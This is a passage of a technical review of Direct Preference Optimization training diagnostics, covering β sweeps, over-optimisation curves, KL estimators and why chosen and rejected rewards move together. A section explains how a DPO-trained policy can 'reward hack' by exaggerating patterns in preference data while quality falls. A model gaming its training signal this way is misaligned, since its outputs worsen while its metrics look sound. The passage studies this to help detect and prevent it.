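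Command R is now an old model and GPT-3.5-Turbo is a weak competitor by current standards, but the same rise and fall in quality has appeared in more recent work. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, 2026) trained Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback with DPO. Each model's win rate against its own starting checkpoint rose during the first few epochs and then dropped significantly. Stopping at the lowest evaluation loss did not select the best checkpoint.

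These runs lasted several epochs, so repeated pairs may have contributed to the decline. Repetition cannot be the only cause, however, because the Command R runs used each pair once.

### Pollanen's sweep over β

Margin and quality can also rank runs differently when the runs use different values of β. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) trained Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B at 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1. For each model, every run started from the same base checkpoint and used LoRA for 200 steps of four pairs. Pollanen then scored the models on short probes by subtracting the log-probability per token of an incorrect answer from that of a correct one, so a positive score means the model favoured the correct answer.

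In LLaMA-2-7B, the correlation between the final margin and the logic score was −0.91, so picking the run with the largest margin would tend to pick one with a low logic score. The score changed little, though, which a correlation doesn't show. Pollanen describes it as frozen across the sweep, and at β = 0.01 it was −0.95. The model was already failing these probes and failed them slightly more at some settings. In Mistral-7B, the correlation between the margin and the logic score was +0.27.

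As in the HelpSteer3 sweep, the margins and log-ratio gaps of the Mistral runs don't move together as β changes. The third column is correct only if the reported margins include β, as they usually do.

| β | Final margin | Log-ratio gap (nats) | Logic score | Negation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 1.4 | 2,800 | −0.40 | +4.25 |
| 0.002 | 3.8 | 1,900 | −0.64 | +5.12 |
| 0.008 | 7.3 | 913 | +0.16 | +3.61 |
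| 0.012 | 4.5 | 375 | +0.15 | +3.67 |
| 0.02 | 5.0 | 250 | −0.02 | +3.17 |
| 0.1 | 8.3 | 83 | −0.38 | +2.02 |

Pollanen describes a larger β as more "alignment pressure", because β multiplies the preference term. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also associates a large β with aggressive movement and a risk of forgetting. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025), which adjusts the training signal for each pair, describes the opposite effect, with a smaller β making updates more aggressive.

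The gaps in the table fit the second view. β affects step size, as the HelpSteer3 section explained, but Pollanen used AdamW, which cancels most of that effect. The run at β = 0.1 had the largest margin and the smallest gap, but also the lowest negation score in the table, so the gap between the training answers can't by itself explain the drop in negation performance. Pollanen doesn't report KL divergence, which would show how far each model's own answers had moved.

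### Damage that persisted after β was lowered

Pollanen also tested whether lowering β partway through a run would undo the damage. One group of Mistral models trained at β = 0.01 for 200 steps. A second group trained at β = 0.02 for 200 steps and then at β = 0.01 for 200 more. Both groups used the same five random seeds.

| Probe | β = 0.01 only | β = 0.02, then 0.01 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
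| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Sycophancy | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

Pollanen calls this hysteresis, a physics term meaning that a system's state depends on its history. But the second group also trained for twice as long, and no group trained for 400 steps at β = 0.01, so longer training alone might have caused the same losses.

The DPO loss gives little reason to expect a recovery. Suppose a pair has a margin of 5 at β = 0.02, which is a gap of 250 nats. If the reference model stays the same, lowering β to 0.01 halves the margin to 2.5 and raises the pair's gradient weight from 0.007 to 0.076. The pair starts contributing again, but its gradient still widens the gap. Returning to an earlier checkpoint would be a better way to undo the damage.

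The probes are also weak evidence for claims about whole abilities. Each ability had only two to four probes. At β = 0.01, Mistral's logic score of +0.04 was the average of +2.38, −0.62 and −1.62, so a single syllogism made the result positive. The main sweep used one seed, and the sign of the logic score could flip between seeds near β = 0.01. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, peaked at β = 0.02, where the logic score was almost zero. Given these limits and the 200 steps of LoRA training, the sweep is better evidence against selecting models by margin than for any particular β.

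### Damage with a flat chosen reward

In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) tracked the margin during training instead of comparing runs with different β. Yuan trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on 549 synthetic pairs about company filings, using LoRA and eight random seeds. The loss combined length-normalised DPO at β = 0.5 with a likelihood term on the chosen answers. Over 180 steps, the margin grew to about 7, equivalent to 14 nats per token.

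The damage depended heavily on the task. Accuracy fell by 0.55 percentage points at extracting details from a filing, by 3.5 points at writing tool calls, and by 30 points, from 93.8% to 63.6%, at sorting questions into five categories. Sorting accuracy fell early, to 81.6% at a margin of about 1 and 58.7% at about 3, then recovered slightly while the margin more than doubled.

Throughout these runs, the average chosen reward stayed between −0.07 and +0.05, so the damage could not be detected from it. At least 96% of the margin came from the falling rejected reward. Yuan didn't run a version without the likelihood term, so it is unclear which part of the training caused the damage.

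The margin at which the damage occurred is not a safe threshold for other runs. Yuan trained the adapters on a model compressed to four bits per weight. Their average margin on the training pairs was 7.1 on that model and 2.95 on the uncompressed one.

The answers also need to be scored carefully. At a margin of about 3, strict text matching gave an extraction accuracy of 61.6%, which looked like a collapse. When Yuan counted "Item 1" and "1" as the same answer, accuracy was 98.8%.

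### What reward hacking can mean in DPO

In RLHF, reward hacking means the policy produces answers that the reward model scores highly but people dislike. One can detect it by comparing the reward model's scores with human judgements.

DPO's implicit reward changes whenever the policy does. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that the policy is always the best possible policy for its own implicit reward, given the KL penalty. This follows from the formula for the optimal policy in the opening section. Putting the implicit reward into that formula gives

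π_ref × exp(β log(π/π_ref)/β) = π_ref × π/π_ref = π.

This is true of a good model, a bad model and an untrained one, so we cannot use a high implicit reward on the policy's own answers to tell hacking from learning. The average implicit reward over those answers equals β times the policy's KL divergence from the reference. Checking KL divergence, as von Csefalvay advises, therefore shows how far the policy has moved, but not whether its answers have improved or worsened.

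The implicit reward can still be wrong, because the data compares only two answers to each prompt while training changes the probabilities of many others. The policy may exaggerate a pattern in the chosen answers, as happened with headings in the experiment by Geng and colleagues. This exaggeration is the closest DPO equivalent of reward hacking. Phuc, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) note in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* that models trained with DPO and similar methods can get worse during training, even though these methods use no separate reward model.

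Barla and colleagues attribute the problem to limited data. DPO treats its estimate of the reward as exact, so it can favour an answer with a slightly higher estimate even when that estimate is much less certain. They train several models on separate parts of the data and favour answers that have a reasonably high probability under all of them. With two or three models, win rates rose and then stabilised instead of dropping.

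A climbing chosen reward is therefore not a reliable sign of reward hacking. In the Command R and Qwen3.5 runs, the answers got worse while the chosen reward fell or stayed flat. A positive chosen reward can also be a good sign. It was the most useful signal for choosing a checkpoint among Tang's 16 configurations for the customer-service model.

To settle the question, one can save checkpoints during the run, have each answer the same held-out prompts, and compare the quality of those answers with the starting model's. The chosen reward on held-out pairs then helps distinguish between possible explanations for a rising training reward.

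| Held-out chosen reward | Quality of new answers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Also rises | Improves | The model is learning something useful |
| Also rises | Falls | The model is exploiting a pattern in the preference data |
| Stays flat | Flat or falls | The model is memorising training answers |

The judge should not be the model that labelled the training pairs, because that model may share the bias the policy has learned. Reading some of the answers is a useful check on any judge. Tasks with strict formats also need their own tests.

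The comparison also needs enough prompts. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a DPO run on a summarisation task whose win rate reached 52.3% during training and ended at 49.2%. If the two checkpoints were tested on separate sets of prompts, each set would need about 2,000 prompts for a drop of that size to exceed two standard errors. Using the same prompts for both can reduce that number.

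## Win rates that peak and fall as drift grows: the summarisation experiments

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) compares the quality of a model's answers with its KL divergence from the reference model, whereas the Command R experiments compared quality with the likelihood of the training answers. Win rates rose with KL divergence up to a point and then fell, often before a run finished its first pass through the data.

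### Over-optimisation without a reward model

The idea of over-optimisation comes from RLHF. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when a language model trains too long against an imperfect reward model. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then used reinforcement learning to train a language model to score highly on a proxy. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

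A DPO run has no proxy score to compare with a gold one. The implicit reward can't serve as the proxy, because its average over the policy's own answers is β times the KL divergence from the reference, as the previous section explained. Rafailov and colleagues instead define over-optimisation with two quantities that can be measured in any DPO run. KL divergence measures how much optimisation has taken place, and a judge's win rate measures how good the answers are. A run over-optimises when its win rate falls as its KL divergence grows.

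### The TL;DR runs

The team used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with about 92,000 pairs of summaries. They trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open research models. Each model went through SFT on TL;DR, then one epoch of preference training with DPO, IPO or SLiC (a hinge loss with its cut-off at a margin of 1). The team tried seven values of β for each combination of model size and loss. To score a model, they had it summarise 256 held-out posts and asked GPT-4 Turbo to compare each summary with the one in the dataset.

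With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. The final KL divergence clearly depended on β, and the loosely constrained runs, those with the lowest β, drifted furthest. The runs used RMSProp, which, like AdamW, divides each gradient by its recent size, so the reversal β caused under SGD in the HelpSteer3 sweep should not occur here.

The loosely constrained runs gave their best summaries about a quarter of the way through the epoch and then got worse. At 128 pairs per step, that is about 180 steps, and the learning rate warmed up over the first 150. These runs therefore peaked soon after reaching their full learning rate. The team tested only a few checkpoints per run, so the true peaks could be somewhat earlier or later.

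At the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model over-optimised sooner than the two larger models, starting almost immediately. It also reached much higher KL divergences and had lower win rates. IPO, which trains towards a finite gap between the rewards of the two answers, generally drifted less than DPO and SLiC. With IPO, the 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or no over-optimisation.

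The effect of model size differs from what Gao and colleagues found in RLHF, where policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. One likely reason is that they used the same size of reward model for both policies. In DPO, the policy also acts as the reward model, so a larger policy is also a better reward model.

A win rate near 50% measured on 256 prompts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a small drop between two checkpoints could be due to chance. The rise and fall is convincing because it recurs across methods, model sizes and values of β. Rafailov and colleagues also found it with Google's Gemma2-2b on Anthropic's HH dialogue dataset.

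### A formula for the hump

Gao and colleagues had found that one formula describes the gold score in reinforcement learning. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, it is

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

This β is a fitted constant, unrelated to DPO's β. With the fitted constants renamed a and b to avoid confusion, the formula is R(d) = d(a − b log d). Rafailov and colleagues fitted the same formula to their win rates, and its typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence.

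The peak is where the derivative, a − b − b log d, equals zero. That gives

d* = e^(a/b − 1), with a height of R(d*) = b × d*.

For example, suppose R is the gain in win rate over the SFT model, in percentage points, with a = 10 and b = 5. R then peaks at d = e, about 2.72.

| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 2 | 13.1 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 13.6 |
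| 16 | 4 | 12.3 |
| 36 | 6 | 6.2 |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | 0 |

The curve is fairly flat near its peak, so a run doesn't have to stop exactly there. Stopping too early also loses less of the gain than stopping too late. For any positive a and b, a run that stops at a quarter of the peak's KL divergence keeps 85% of the maximum gain, while one that continues to four times that divergence keeps 61%. At about 7.4 times, the gain falls to zero.

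These proportions depend on the choice of formula. A quadratic in d, which Gao and colleagues used for choosing the best of n sampled answers, fitted the DPO win rates about equally well. With that curve, the gain disappears at four times the best KL divergence instead of 7.4 times. The logarithmic formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues caution that it probably fails when d is very small.

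### Accuracy and loss do not find the peak

Reward accuracy and loss are much easier to log than win rates, but neither is a good substitute. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between a checkpoint's reward accuracy and its win rate.

For IPO, accuracy and win rate had a weak positive correlation, but only because the plot combined three model sizes. The larger models classified the pairs better and wrote better summaries. Among checkpoints of any one size, neither higher accuracy nor lower loss went with a higher win rate. These metrics were therefore uninformative for the usual task of choosing between checkpoints of a single model.

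### Why the chosen reward should fall

A falling chosen reward looks like a fault, since DPO is supposed to favour the chosen answers. Rafailov and colleagues explain why it is often expected. As the section on the forum run noted, the log-ratio averaged over the reference model's own answers is minus a KL divergence. If SFT has taught the reference model to write answers like the chosen ones, then

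average of log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) ≈ −KL(π_ref ‖ π).

The average chosen reward should therefore become more negative as the policy moves away.

This happens even when the policy changes for the better. Suppose the reference model gives three possible summaries, A, B and C, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and A is the best. Training changes the probabilities to 70%, 25% and 5%. The average log-ratio, weighted by the reference model's probabilities, is

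0.5 × log(0.70/0.50) + 0.3 × log(0.25/0.30) + 0.2 × log(0.05/0.20) ≈ −0.16.

The best summary has become more likely, but its gain cannot offset the losses on the other two. Any change would make the average negative.

The chosen reward can therefore serve as a rough gauge of drift. Dividing it by −β estimates the KL divergence, so a held-out chosen reward of −1.6 at β = 0.1 suggests about 16 nats, or d = 4. The estimate is useful only if the reference model writes answers like the chosen ones. One can check this by comparing the reference model's log-probability per token on the chosen answers with its log-probability per token on its own samples. If the two are far apart, the estimate is unreliable. A positive average chosen reward, like the +15 in the forum run, makes the estimate unusable.

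This KL divergence takes the two models in the same order as the penalty that Fisch and colleagues propose, which is the reverse of RLHF's order. It is therefore less sensitive than RLHF's penalty to new answers that the reference model would almost never have given.

When Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rate against the square root of this estimate, they again found a peak. As the chosen reward fell, summaries improved at first and then got worse. Some fall seems to accompany improvement under this kind of training, so a fall alone does not show which side of the peak a run is on. A later section covers runs in which the falling probability of the chosen answers did direct harm.

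### What the loss leaves unconstrained

If the chosen and rejected answers both become less likely, other answers must become more likely. The DPO loss has no term for those other answers. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that has three possible answers, A, B and C. In the data, A beats B in one comparison and B beats A in the other. If the reference model gives A and B the same probability, the loss is lowest when the policy also gives them equal probability.

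The policy (0.5, 0.5, 0), which splits its probability between A and B, meets this condition. So does (0, 0, 1), which always answers C, though only as a limit, because the loss takes logarithms of the probabilities. The two policies have the same loss, and the data provides no evidence about whether C is good.

The example has an exact minimum because its labels contradict each other, but the same freedom exists with ordinary data. In the next example, A is the chosen answer, B is the rejected one, C is absent from the data and β is 0.1.

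| Model | A | B | C | DPO loss | KL(π ‖ π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 0.693 | 0 |
| Policy 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.585 | 0.38 |
| Policy 2 | 1% | 0.1% | 98.9% | 0.585 | 4.5 |

Both policies make A ten times as likely as B, so they have the same DPO loss. They also have the same IPO loss, which likewise depends only on the gap between A and B. RLHF's KL penalty would be about 12 times as large for policy 2, because it averages over the answers the policy gives, which here are nearly all C.

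The TL;DR pairs contain at most 184,000 summaries, a tiny fraction of those a model could write, so in principle a vast number of policies have the same loss. A real network can't set each summary's probability independently, because all summaries share the same weights and raising the probability of one also changes those of similar ones. It takes an experiment to find out which of the possible policies training produces.

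Rafailov and colleagues built a small test in which a recurrent network chooses a path through a tree, with three branches at each step. They trained it on three example paths, then on a single preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all tended to move substantial probability to paths outside the training data, at β values from 0.01 to 0.5. The amount varied considerably between repeated DPO runs. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) reports the same shift on average when the DPO test is run with 100 random seeds.

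### What raising β buys and costs

Von Csefalvay advises raising β or lowering the learning rate when KL divergence grows. In the TL;DR runs, a higher β left the policy closer to the reference at the end of the epoch, which can keep a run from going far past the peak win rate. But if β is too high, the run ends before the win rate peaks and misses some of the possible improvement.

A policy can also change in the wrong way while staying close to the reference. For each checkpoint, Rafailov and colleagues sampled new summaries and measured how much of the variation in the summaries' log-ratios was explained by length alone. Length explained more of the variation in the small models, and in models of every size when the KL budget was tight. Much of the change in a tightly constrained policy may therefore be in a simple feature such as length.

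Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation. The team tried a length-corrected version of DPO on the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The corrected model had higher length-adjusted win rates, but they still peaked and then fell, and this pattern may even have become more pronounced. Over part of the KL range, the corrected model did worse than the standard one. Length is only one pattern that a policy can exaggerate, and correcting for it leaves answers outside the data as unconstrained as before.

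Phuc and colleagues explain why β restrains drift only near the reference. For a small log-ratio gap Δ, the DPO loss of a pair is approximately

log 2 − βΔ/2 + β²Δ²/8.

The term in Δ pushes the answers apart, and the term in Δ² counteracts this. If the policy had generated the pairs, the average gradient of the squared term would point in the same direction as the gradient of the KL divergence, so the term would work as a KL penalty. But DPO's pairs come from a fixed dataset, and the two gradients stop matching as the policy moves away from the model that generated the pairs. In an example with four possible answers, the gradients were closely aligned at high β, but at low β, where the policy moved further, they diverged and could even point in opposing directions.

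Raising β and stopping early may have much the same effect. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty in reinforcement learning made training settle at a lower KL divergence, but did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. They warn that the result could depend on their hyperparameters. Single curves describe the TL;DR runs across different β values, which suggests something similar for DPO. If so, it makes sense to look for the peak among one run's checkpoints, as suggested for the forum run, before searching over β. Raising β is worth trying when the win rate peaks so early that most of the data goes unused.

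### Measuring KL on sampled answers

Finding where a run sits on the curve requires a careful estimate of KL divergence. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) compare several estimators in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*.

The simplest way to estimate the KL divergence between the policy and the reference is to sample answers from the policy and average log π(answer) − log π_ref(answer). This average is correct in expectation but noisy. If one answer has log-probabilities of −110 under the policy and −115 under the reference, and another has −120 and −118, the differences are 5 and −2, and the estimate is 1.5 nats. An unlucky sample can give a negative estimate, although the true KL divergence is never negative.

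A popular alternative, from John Schulman, adds π_ref/π − 1 to each difference. The added term averages zero over the policy's answers, and the sum is never negative. In the example, the two values become about 4.0 and 4.4. But an answer whose log-probability is 10 nats lower under the policy than under the reference contributes about 22,000, enough to dominate an average over a few hundred answers. Amini and colleagues show that this estimator does not always reduce the noise and can have unbounded variance.

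They recommend computing the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at every position in a sampled answer, summing over the whole vocabulary. Adding these values across positions gives the estimate for that answer. Like the simple average, this estimate is correct in expectation. It is never negative, and its variance is never higher than that of the simple average. The method takes little extra computation because both models already produce these probabilities when they score the answer.

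All of these estimates require answers sampled from the policy's full distribution, at temperature 1 and without excluding unlikely tokens. Otherwise the average also depends on the sampling settings. It also helps to use the same prompts for every checkpoint and to note whether the result is per answer or per token. At 0.5 nats per token, a 40-token summary has a total of 20 nats and a 300-token answer has 150.

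KL divergence works best for comparing checkpoints from the same method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning had a far higher KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar improvement. They point out that a policy can also change in ways that increase KL divergence without making the answers better or worse.

### What later experiments add

The Pythia models are small and old, but win rates also peak early in TL;DR runs with newer models. Phuc and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B for two epochs and judged the outputs with a gold reward model. At β = 0.01, DPO's win rate peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined. Adding an SFT loss or a length correction did not prevent the decline.

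The paper's own remedy multiplies each pair's loss by the product of π/π_ref for its two answers, up to a cap. In the opening section's worked pair, the chosen answer gained 5 nats and the rejected one lost 20, so the weight would be e^(−15), or about 3 × 10⁻⁷. Pairs whose answers have become much less likely overall therefore contribute almost nothing to training. At β = 0.01 the drift levelled off at about d = 5.5, or 30 nats, and the win rate did not decline. The effect is similar to early stopping, but no judge is needed to choose the stopping point.

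In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), Pipano, Sabach and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR for four epochs at β = 0.01. They compared DPO with two methods that change the formula for the implicit reward. χPO, from *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024), adds the ratio π/π_ref to the logarithm of that ratio, which DPO uses alone. This strongly discourages large increases in probability. Suppose β is 0.1 and one answer's reward is 1 higher than that of an answer whose probability stays the same. The optimal DPO policy would make the better answer about 22,000 times as likely as before, compared with about 9 times for the optimal χPO policy.

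The team's own method, SquaredPO, divides the log-ratio by π/π_ref. When an answer has become a tenth as likely, its effective β is ten times as high, which counteracts a further fall in its probability. The table gives win rates against the starting model.

| Epochs | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

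SquaredPO avoided DPO's collapse, but it never did much better than the model it started from. The best result in the table was DPO's after one epoch, so on this task, stopping DPO there would have worked at least as well as changing the loss. Pipano and colleagues didn't tune the settings for SquaredPO, so it might do better with tuning.

Of the individual chosen answers that became less likely in the first epoch of the DPO run, 99.6% kept getting less likely in each of the next three. The average chosen reward was therefore not a mixture of falls and recoveries, and training for longer would not have reversed the trend.

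Another approach is to penalise answers that the DPO loss doesn't cover. Raheja and Pochhi describe HyPO, which keeps DPO's loss on the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty measured on answers sampled from the current policy. In the three-answer example, this penalty would differ between the two policies that have the same DPO loss. The drawback is that the model has to generate answers during training.

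Gorbatovski and colleagues' results suggest that drift may not be harmful in itself. They updated the reference model during training, either by blending some of the policy's weights into it at every step or by replacing it with a copy of the policy at fixed intervals. With Pythia 2.8B on HH, these runs moved further from the original model than standard DPO before quality fell, and gave better answers at the same high KL divergence. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model, replacing the reference every 32 steps raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 18.2% to 27.7%. A KL limit that suits standard DPO could therefore be too strict for a method that updates the reference.

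Each time the trainer copies the policy into the reference, every reward and margin in the log returns to 0. The chosen reward then reflects only the change since the last copy, so measuring total drift requires keeping the original model and estimating the policy's KL divergence from it.

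## Chosen and rejected rewards that move together or converge: Mistral and Llama on TL;DR

The chosen and rejected reward curves meet at zero whenever the trainer resets the reference. According to von Csefalvay's post, if they approach each other at any other time, the cause may be a learning rate that is too high or catastrophic forgetting, in which new training destroys something the model had learned.

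However, people use "converging" for at least three patterns. The chosen and rejected curves may rise and fall together while the gap between them holds steady or grows, they may never separate, or they may separate and later come back together. Only the last pattern suggests that the policy is losing a distinction it had learned.

### Two curves that move in step

In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train the chat models Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B on TL;DR summaries. They trained for one epoch with LoRA, β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, and tracked the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected summaries in held-out pairs.

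DPO widened the gap between the chosen and rejected log-probabilities in both runs, as intended, but the two moved up and down together. Over the whole run, both rose in Mistral and fell in Llama. The rewards follow the same paths, scaled by β. A shared fall of 10 nats lowers both rewards by 1.0 and leaves the margin unchanged.

A rising margin therefore doesn't guarantee that the rejected answers become less likely. In the Mistral run they became more likely, which would be a serious problem if they were unsafe. In the Llama run the chosen summaries lost probability, and the next section covers where such lost probability goes.

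### When each answer rises or falls

Let a be the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability with respect to the weights, and b the gradient of the rejected answer's. A step of plain gradient descent on one pair moves the weights by C(a − b), where C is the learning rate times β times the gradient weight σ(−m). For a small step, each log-probability changes by the dot product of its own gradient with that movement:

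change in log π(chosen) ≈ C(‖a‖² − a·b),

change in log π(rejected) ≈ C(a·b − ‖b‖²).

The chosen answer rises if a·b is smaller than ‖a‖², and the rejected answer falls if a·b is smaller than ‖b‖². Yuan and colleagues call this dependence of each answer on the other's gradient "gradient entanglement". A model with two weights is enough to show every case. The changes below are in units of C.

| a (chosen) | b (rejected) | a·b | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Change in gap |
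|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (3, −1) | 8 | +2 | −2 | +4 |
| (2, 1) | (4, 1) | 9 | −4 | −8 | +4 |
| (4, 1) | (2, 1) | 9 | +8 | +4 | +4 |
| (3, 1) | (3.1, 1) | 10.3 | −0.30 | −0.31 | +0.01 |

The gap grows by the same amount in the first three pairs, although the chosen answer rises in two of them and falls in the other. In the last row, the gradients are nearly identical and both answers fall by about 30 times as much as the gap grows, so their curves would look like one line on a plot.

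C multiplies every change, so a lower learning rate shrinks the changes without reversing any of them. It therefore can't make the curves move apart in opposite directions.

The condition is easier to apply to real gradients when written with their cosine similarity, a·b/(‖a‖‖b‖), which is 1 when they point the same way. The chosen answer becomes more likely if the cosine is below ‖a‖/‖b‖, and the rejected answer becomes less likely if the cosine is below ‖b‖/‖a‖. In the TL;DR runs the cosine was mostly between 0.8 and 0.9, and at 0.85 both happen only if the chosen gradient is 85% to 118% of the length of the rejected one.

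Yuan and colleagues found that the gradient for the rejected answer was often larger than the gradient for the chosen one, which makes it more likely that the probabilities of both answers fall. One possible reason is that the rejected answer is longer, so its gradient is summed over more tokens. Another is that unlikely tokens have larger gradients, so the imbalance may grow as training makes the rejected answer less likely.

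### How shared words tie two answers together

Two answers to the same prompt often contain the same words in similar contexts. DPO raises the probability of a shared word in the chosen answer and lowers it in the rejected one. Because the contexts are similar, the two updates act on nearly the same weights.

Suppose the chosen answer is "Positive sentiment" and the rejected answer is "Negative sentiment". The model gives "sentiment" a probability of 90% after "Positive" and 60% after "Negative". The gradient is larger where the word is less likely, so the downward push from the rejected answer outweighs the upward push from the chosen one. In a simplified model that Yuan and colleagues analyse, with only two possible next words, the log-probability of "sentiment" in the chosen answer falls by 0.06 units. The log-probability of "Positive" rises by 1 unit if "Positive" and "Negative" were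 equally likely at the start. Seventeen shared words like "sentiment" would cancel the gain on "Positive", the only word that distinguishes the chosen answer from the rejected one.

The team tested this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. With one-word answers, the chosen answer became more likely. When both answers ended in "sentiment", the chosen answer became less likely, and its probability fell further when they ended in "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while the gradients for the words the answers shared were closely aligned.

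The condition is less reliable as an exact test. In the runs with shared endings, the measured gradients met the condition for the chosen answer's probability to rise, but the probability fell. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the small-step approximation wasn't accurate enough.

They outline two remedies but test neither. One divides a and b by their own lengths before subtracting them. The chosen answer's change is then proportional to 1 − cosine, which is never negative, and the rejected answer's change is never positive. Both changes are tiny when the cosine is close to 1, so the learning rate would need retuning. The other learns which tokens distinguish the answers and applies the loss only to those.

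In the TL;DR runs, methods that explicitly reward the chosen answer's likelihood consistently raised it. Length-normalised losses should help when the chosen and rejected answers differ greatly in length, but the per-token log-probabilities of both still fell together.

### Curves that never separate

If the chosen and rejected reward curves overlap from the start, the steps may be too small, as in the HelpSteer3 sweep. The labels may also contain too little information to learn from.

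In *Learning from Saturated Data*, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) selected school mathematics problems from GSM8K that Qwen3-1.7B-Base solved on all eight attempts. They then paired correct answers and had a judge choose the better one in each pair. When the same small model was the judge, the reward margin stayed near zero throughout DPO. When a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model was the judge, the margin grew steadily and accuracy rose from 67.8% to 75.5%. Both runs used the same policy and problems, so the different labels probably explain the result, although each run used its own best settings. The small judge's rankings had a slight negative correlation with the larger judge's.

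The flat margin did little harm on GSM8K, where accuracy with the small judge's labels was 69.3%. The same kind of labels did much more damage on a task that involved adding and subtracting a series of numbers. Hiss and colleagues trained on easy sums and tested on harder ones, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and four epochs at every β. In the table, pass@1 is the share of answers that are correct, and pass@8 is the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts. The last column, calculated from the DPO loss, is the log-ratio gap at which a pair's gradient weight falls to 1%.

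| β | pass@1 | pass@8 | Gap at 1% weight (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.06% | 26% | 46 |
| 0.3 | 6.50% | 31% | 15 |
| 0.5 | 8.75% | 38% | 9.2 |
| 2 | 12.81% | 52% | 2.3 |
| 5 | 13.56% | 53% | 0.9 |

The untrained model scored 10.63% on pass@1, so DPO at the usual β of 0.1 halved its accuracy. SFT on correct answers to the same easy problems reached 14.62%, slightly above DPO's best result of 13.56%. With only 200 test problems, that difference could easily be chance, but the drop at β = 0.1 is too large to dismiss.

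Hiss and colleagues suggest that the model was learning from nearly arbitrary preferences. The last column shows why a high β would help in that case. At β = 5, a pair almost stops contributing once its gap reaches 1 nat, so bad labels can do little to move the policy, though better labels would remove the cause. The sweep kept the learning rate fixed, so it doesn't show whether a lower one would have worked as well.

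Training on tied pairs can also keep the chosen and rejected rewards close together. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) reports DPO runs on Chinese–English translation with a 7-billion-parameter BLOOMZ model. Adding pairs of equally good translations kept the margin on pairs with a clear preference well below where it was in a run without ties. The gradient weights stayed high because progress on the clear pairs raised the loss on the tied ones. As with flipped labels, a higher learning rate would not resolve this conflict.

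### Why a pair does not close its own gap

A gap that opens and then closes needs a different explanation, because a small DPO step on one pair never narrows that pair's gap. As the HelpSteer3 section showed, the gap's change is proportional to the squared length of its gradient, which here is a − b. The change is therefore C‖a − b‖², which is positive unless the two gradients are identical. It is positive in every row of the table of two-weight examples.

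The formula holds for plain gradient descent on a single pair with the ordinary DPO loss, when the step is small enough that the gradient stays roughly constant. If the gap closes, at least one of these conditions isn't met, or the curve covers pairs the model isn't training on.

A large step can fail by overshooting. Suppose the gap is Δ = 4w − w², where w is a single weight that starts at 0. The gradient there is 4, so a step of size C moves w to 4C and the gap to 16C − 16C². At C = 0.1 the gap grows to 1.44, close to the 1.6 that the gradient predicts. At C = 1 it returns to zero, and at C = 1.5 it is −12. Halving the learning rate halves the useful 16C term but quarters the harmful 16C² term, so a lower rate is the right remedy for overshooting.

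An added loss term can also narrow the gap. An SFT term, for example, moves the weights along a to make the chosen answer more likely. For the second pair in the table, with a = (2, 1) and b = (4, 1), this raises the chosen answer by 5 units and the rejected one by 9. In general, an SFT term narrows the gap whenever a·b exceeds ‖a‖², which is exactly when DPO alone would lower the chosen answer. Some narrowing may then be acceptable if it keeps that answer likely. IPO and label smoothing also reduce gaps that exceed their targets, as described earlier.

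### When fitting one pair undoes another

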